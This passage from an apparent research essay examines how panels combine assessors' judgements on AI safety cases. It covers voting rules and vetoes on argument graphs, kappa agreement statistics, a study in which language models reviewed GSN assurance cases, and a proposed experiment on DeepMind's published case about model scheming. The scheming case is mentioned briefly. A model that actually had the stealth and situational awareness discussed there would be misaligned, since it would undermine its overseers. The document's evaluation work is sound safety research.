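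This also limits what a safety panel can learn from the finding about fairness. The group used majority voting throughout, because participants thought it was fair by definition and were willing to accept results they disagreed with. If the vote had lost a claim that all five accepted, the loss would have appeared in the lists they weren't using, and Dickie doesn't report whether this happened. The trial therefore gives some evidence that people will accept a majority vote on arrows, but none about how often such a vote loses conclusions they all share.

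### Choosing the rule after seeing the result

Dickie also describes an imaginary session in which a town council consults six people about a new shopping centre: three residents, two local business representatives and the council's treasurer. One statement is that noise from the centre would harm residents' quality of life. The host previews nomination, which gives two positions, one for the centre and one against it because of the noise. The host then gives the three residents a joint veto because they know most about the matter. They don't all accept that the noise is a reason to reject the centre, so the objection disappears and the proposal stands.

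The example is meant to show how useful the platform could be, but it also shows that a veto can work against its purpose. Because the veto applies to arrows, a single resident who doesn't mind the noise can delete an objection that the other two consider decisive, even though giving residents a veto sounds like a way to protect them from noise. A safety panel that gave its cyber experts a joint veto could lose a cyber objection in the same way.

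In a later round, the host excludes the business representatives and chooses a quota of three out of four, which lets the residents overrule the treasurer about the cost of new roads. ArgSolve lets the host preview the outcome of each rule before choosing one. Dickie suggests that a host could use this preview to find a rule that preserves the group's agreement, but a host could just as easily use it to find one that gives the answer she wants.

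The later journal article by Dickie and colleagues includes a case study on combining opinions about the treatment of long COVID patients. Medical treatment is closer to safety assessment than a debate about remote work is, since experts may agree on the evidence and still disagree about what it supports. But the article uses the case study to illustrate its method and theorems, and does not test whether a panel makes better decisions with that method.

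### How far do human assessors agree?

How often a vote goes wrong depends on how much assessors disagree, and there is little published evidence about how much they disagree on safety cases. Diemert lists subjectivity among the problems with numerical methods for assessing confidence, but someone designing a panel would need to know how large the differences between assessors are. The six reviewers of DeepMind's case wrote down their doubts separately, and a study of agreement would need records like these.

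The exercise on security controls described earlier does give a figure: two assessors chose the same score, from 0 to 3, for 60% of the controls. This is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have agreed by chance. Researchers often correct for chance with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If the two assessors had used all four scores equally often, chance agreement would be 25% and kappa would be 0.47. If they had used only two scores, equally often, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be only 0.20. The same 60% could therefore reflect moderate agreement or very little.

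Even if the assessors' scores had a high kappa, their reasons could differ. To predict the result of a vote on arrows, researchers would need to know how often assessors accept the same inferences and objections.

### Language models as reviewers

The most detailed agreement figures come from language models. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) asked four models to review assurance cases written in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a widely used way to diagram an argument's claims, strategies and evidence. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, all since superseded by newer models.

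Each model reviewed four cases, including those for a pump that delivers pain relief, part of Baidu's self-driving system and an instant-messaging server. It judged each case separately on four criteria from the GSN standard:

- Comprehension: can a reader trace each claim to its evidence?
- Well-formedness: is the diagram free of structural errors, such as circular arguments and claims without support?
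- Expressive sufficiency: is the argument complete and unambiguous enough to understand?
- Criticism and defeat: do the premises justify the conclusion, and what objections are there?

Yu and colleagues used three kinds of prompt: a basic description of the task, the same description with step-by-step instructions, and those instructions with a worked example. They ran every combination five times, producing 960 reviews. In each review, the model scored the case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed).

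The models' average scores looked similar, ranging from 2.5 to 3.75. But the values of Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, show that the models mostly did not agree about individual cases.

| Criterion | Basic prompt | With steps | With steps and example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | −0.09 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Well-formedness | 0.06 | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Expressive sufficiency | −0.16 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
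| Criticism and defeat | −0.15 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

Yu and colleagues take these values to mean that the models tend to disagree. The values are close to zero, so the models agreed about as often as chance would predict. But these values may exaggerate how much the models disagreed. Fleiss' kappa treats scores of 2 and 3 as being as different as scores of 1 and 5. It also falls if one model is consistently harsher than the others, as DeepSeek-R1 usually was, even if they all rank the cases in the same order. And there were only four cases, which may have been of similar quality, so there were few differences between them for the models to agree on.

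Low agreement between the models on a panel would be a good sign if each found different genuine flaws, but a bad one if their scores were mostly random. Comparing each model's five reviews of the same case could help show which is true. If a model's own reviews differed from each other as much as from the other models' reviews, combining different models would add little beyond averaging out the noise.

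### Were the reviews any good?

In the study by Yu and colleagues, two of the researchers rated a sample of the models' reviews and agreed on guidelines. One of them then rated all 960 reviews from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for informativeness, coherence (no invented or nonsensical content) and usefulness. The study didn't measure whether the models found the same flaws as human reviewers. Yu and colleagues say there is no public set of correct reviews to compare with, because of proprietary and security concerns.

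The instructions mattered more than the choice of model. With the basic prompt, the models' overall ratings were between 2.92 and 3.59 (lower is better). Step-by-step instructions improved them to between 2.02 and 2.58, and adding an example made little further difference. DeepSeek-R1 did best, with an overall rating of 1.95 when given both step-by-step instructions and an example.

A review could be informative without being useful. On criticism and defeat, the criterion that matters most to a panel looking for objections, DeepSeek-R1's reviews with the fullest prompt averaged 1.1 for informativeness but 3.0 for usefulness (lower is better). A detailed list of defeaters from a model therefore isn't necessarily a good one.

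The diagram in the pump case gives the label G3 to two claims, one about preventing too large a dose and the other about preventing too small a dose. Only the claim about too small a dose has supporting evidence. In one review, DeepSeek-R1 correctly noted that the claim about too large a dose had none. Gemini wrongly reported that both lacked evidence, apparently because they shared a label. GPT-4.1 found all five pairs of duplicate labels in one of its reviews, but none of the models did this reliably.

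The Baidu case uses the same testing logs to support one claim about the system's design and another about its operation. DeepSeek-R1 also produced a plausible defeater to this case, which was that the logs might not cover both claims. Yu and colleagues call this a rebuttal, but it is closer to an undercutting defeater under Barrett and colleagues' definitions, because the logs could be accurate and still fail to support one of the claims. A study of whether reviewers find the same types of flaw would have to settle these definitions first, or it would count differences in vocabulary as disagreements.

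Other false alarms came from missing information. The models criticised cases for relying on documents that Yu and colleagues could not supply because they weren't public. Human assessors who see only the public part of a case face the same problem.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the models could help human reviewers but not replace them. Newer models might produce better reviews, but a panel still could not infer from a higher usefulness rating how often the models' judgements match those of experts.

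### A test on a published safety case

Nobody appears to have published an application of bipolar aggregation to a frontier AI safety case. Gorur and colleagues tested merged argument trees, but with language models answering forecasting questions rather than real assessors judging a safety case. A modest experiment could measure how often the failures described by the theorems happen with real assessors.

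DeepMind's scheming case would be a good subject because both the argument and a detailed set of objections to it are public. Its structure also suits Bipolar ABA, where each rule has one premise. DeepMind argues that lacking either stealth or situational awareness is enough to stop the model causing severe harm. An assessor who thinks stealth is necessary for such harm can accept the rule from "the model lacks stealth" to "the model can't cause severe harm", and one persuaded by the CrowdStrike example can reject it.

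The organisers would prepare about 12 statements, including DeepMind's main claims, its test results, the strongest objections and possible replies. They would also define terms such as "severe harm", which DeepMind's reviewers had to define for themselves. Twelve statements give 132 ordered pairs. For each pair, an assessor would say whether accepting the first statement would commit her to accepting the second, to rejecting it, or to neither. At half a minute per pair, this would take just over an hour. Asking about every pair would show whether an assessor had rejected an arrow or never considered it, and asking in both directions would capture both deductive and necessary support.

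The question's wording would need a pilot. If it asks what an assessor "must" accept, cautious people may draw almost no supports, because a test result rarely proves a claim. The vote would then lose few shared conclusions, but only because the graphs contained so few supports. Asking whether one statement gives "enough reason" to accept another might represent assessors' views better. Language models could help find ambiguous statements during the pilot, but their answers shouldn't count as those of human assessors.

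If 15 safety engineers and AI researchers each spent half a day reading the material and answering the questions alone, they would spend seven and a half person-days in total, compared with about four person-months for the review of DeepMind's case. The organisers could form 3,003 different panels of five from their answers and apply every quota from one to five to each. They could also test a mixed rule and a dictatorship. Dickie's program needed about a second to analyse a graph with 150 statements, so the computing would be quick.

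For each panel, the organisers would list the statements that every member's graph makes acceptable under the preferred semantics. If there are S of these across all the panels, and a rule F makes L of them unacceptable in the panel's graph, then

loss rate of F = L/S.

They should also count pairs of statements that every member finds compatible but the panel's graph puts in conflict, like the test score and the access restriction in the invented case. Unanimity can do well on compatibility just by deleting the argument, so the results should also include how many supports each rule keeps and how often the panel accepts a statement that no member's graph allows.

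The theorems provide a check on the software. A dictatorship can never lose a shared verdict, and nomination can never lose a set that every member's graph makes admissible. If either loss appeared in the results, the program or the data would contain a mistake.

After drawing her graph, each assessor should say directly which statements she accepts, because her graph may not match her opinions, as happened with Assessor 1 in the invented case. If this happened often, the loss rate would accurately describe the graphs but not the assessors' opinions. The direct answers would also let the organisers compare a vote on arrows with a vote on verdicts.

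Fifteen assessors would be enough to find out whether panels ever lose a shared verdict, but not to establish that such losses are rare. Fifteen people can form 3,003 different panels of five, but these panels share members, and at most three can be formed with no members in common. If none of those three lost a shared verdict, the true proportion of panels that do could still be as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. To show that the proportion is below 5%, the organisers would need 59 separate panels with no losses, which means 295 assessors. Using several safety cases would show whether the results depend on the argument, but it wouldn't replace recruiting more people.

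A second round could test whether discussion helps. The assessors would see each other's anonymised answers and reasons, then revise their own. If split answers to objections were causing most of the losses, showing everyone the full list of answers should reduce those losses. The organisers would have to keep the original graphs for comparison.

The organisers could also write a short artificial case containing steps they know are unsound, such as a conclusion about the current model that relies entirely on tests of an older version. They could then measure how often assessors accept unsound steps and reject sound ones, and how often two assessors make the same mistake. A panel could choose its quota using these error rates instead of the 20% assumed in the earlier calculations.
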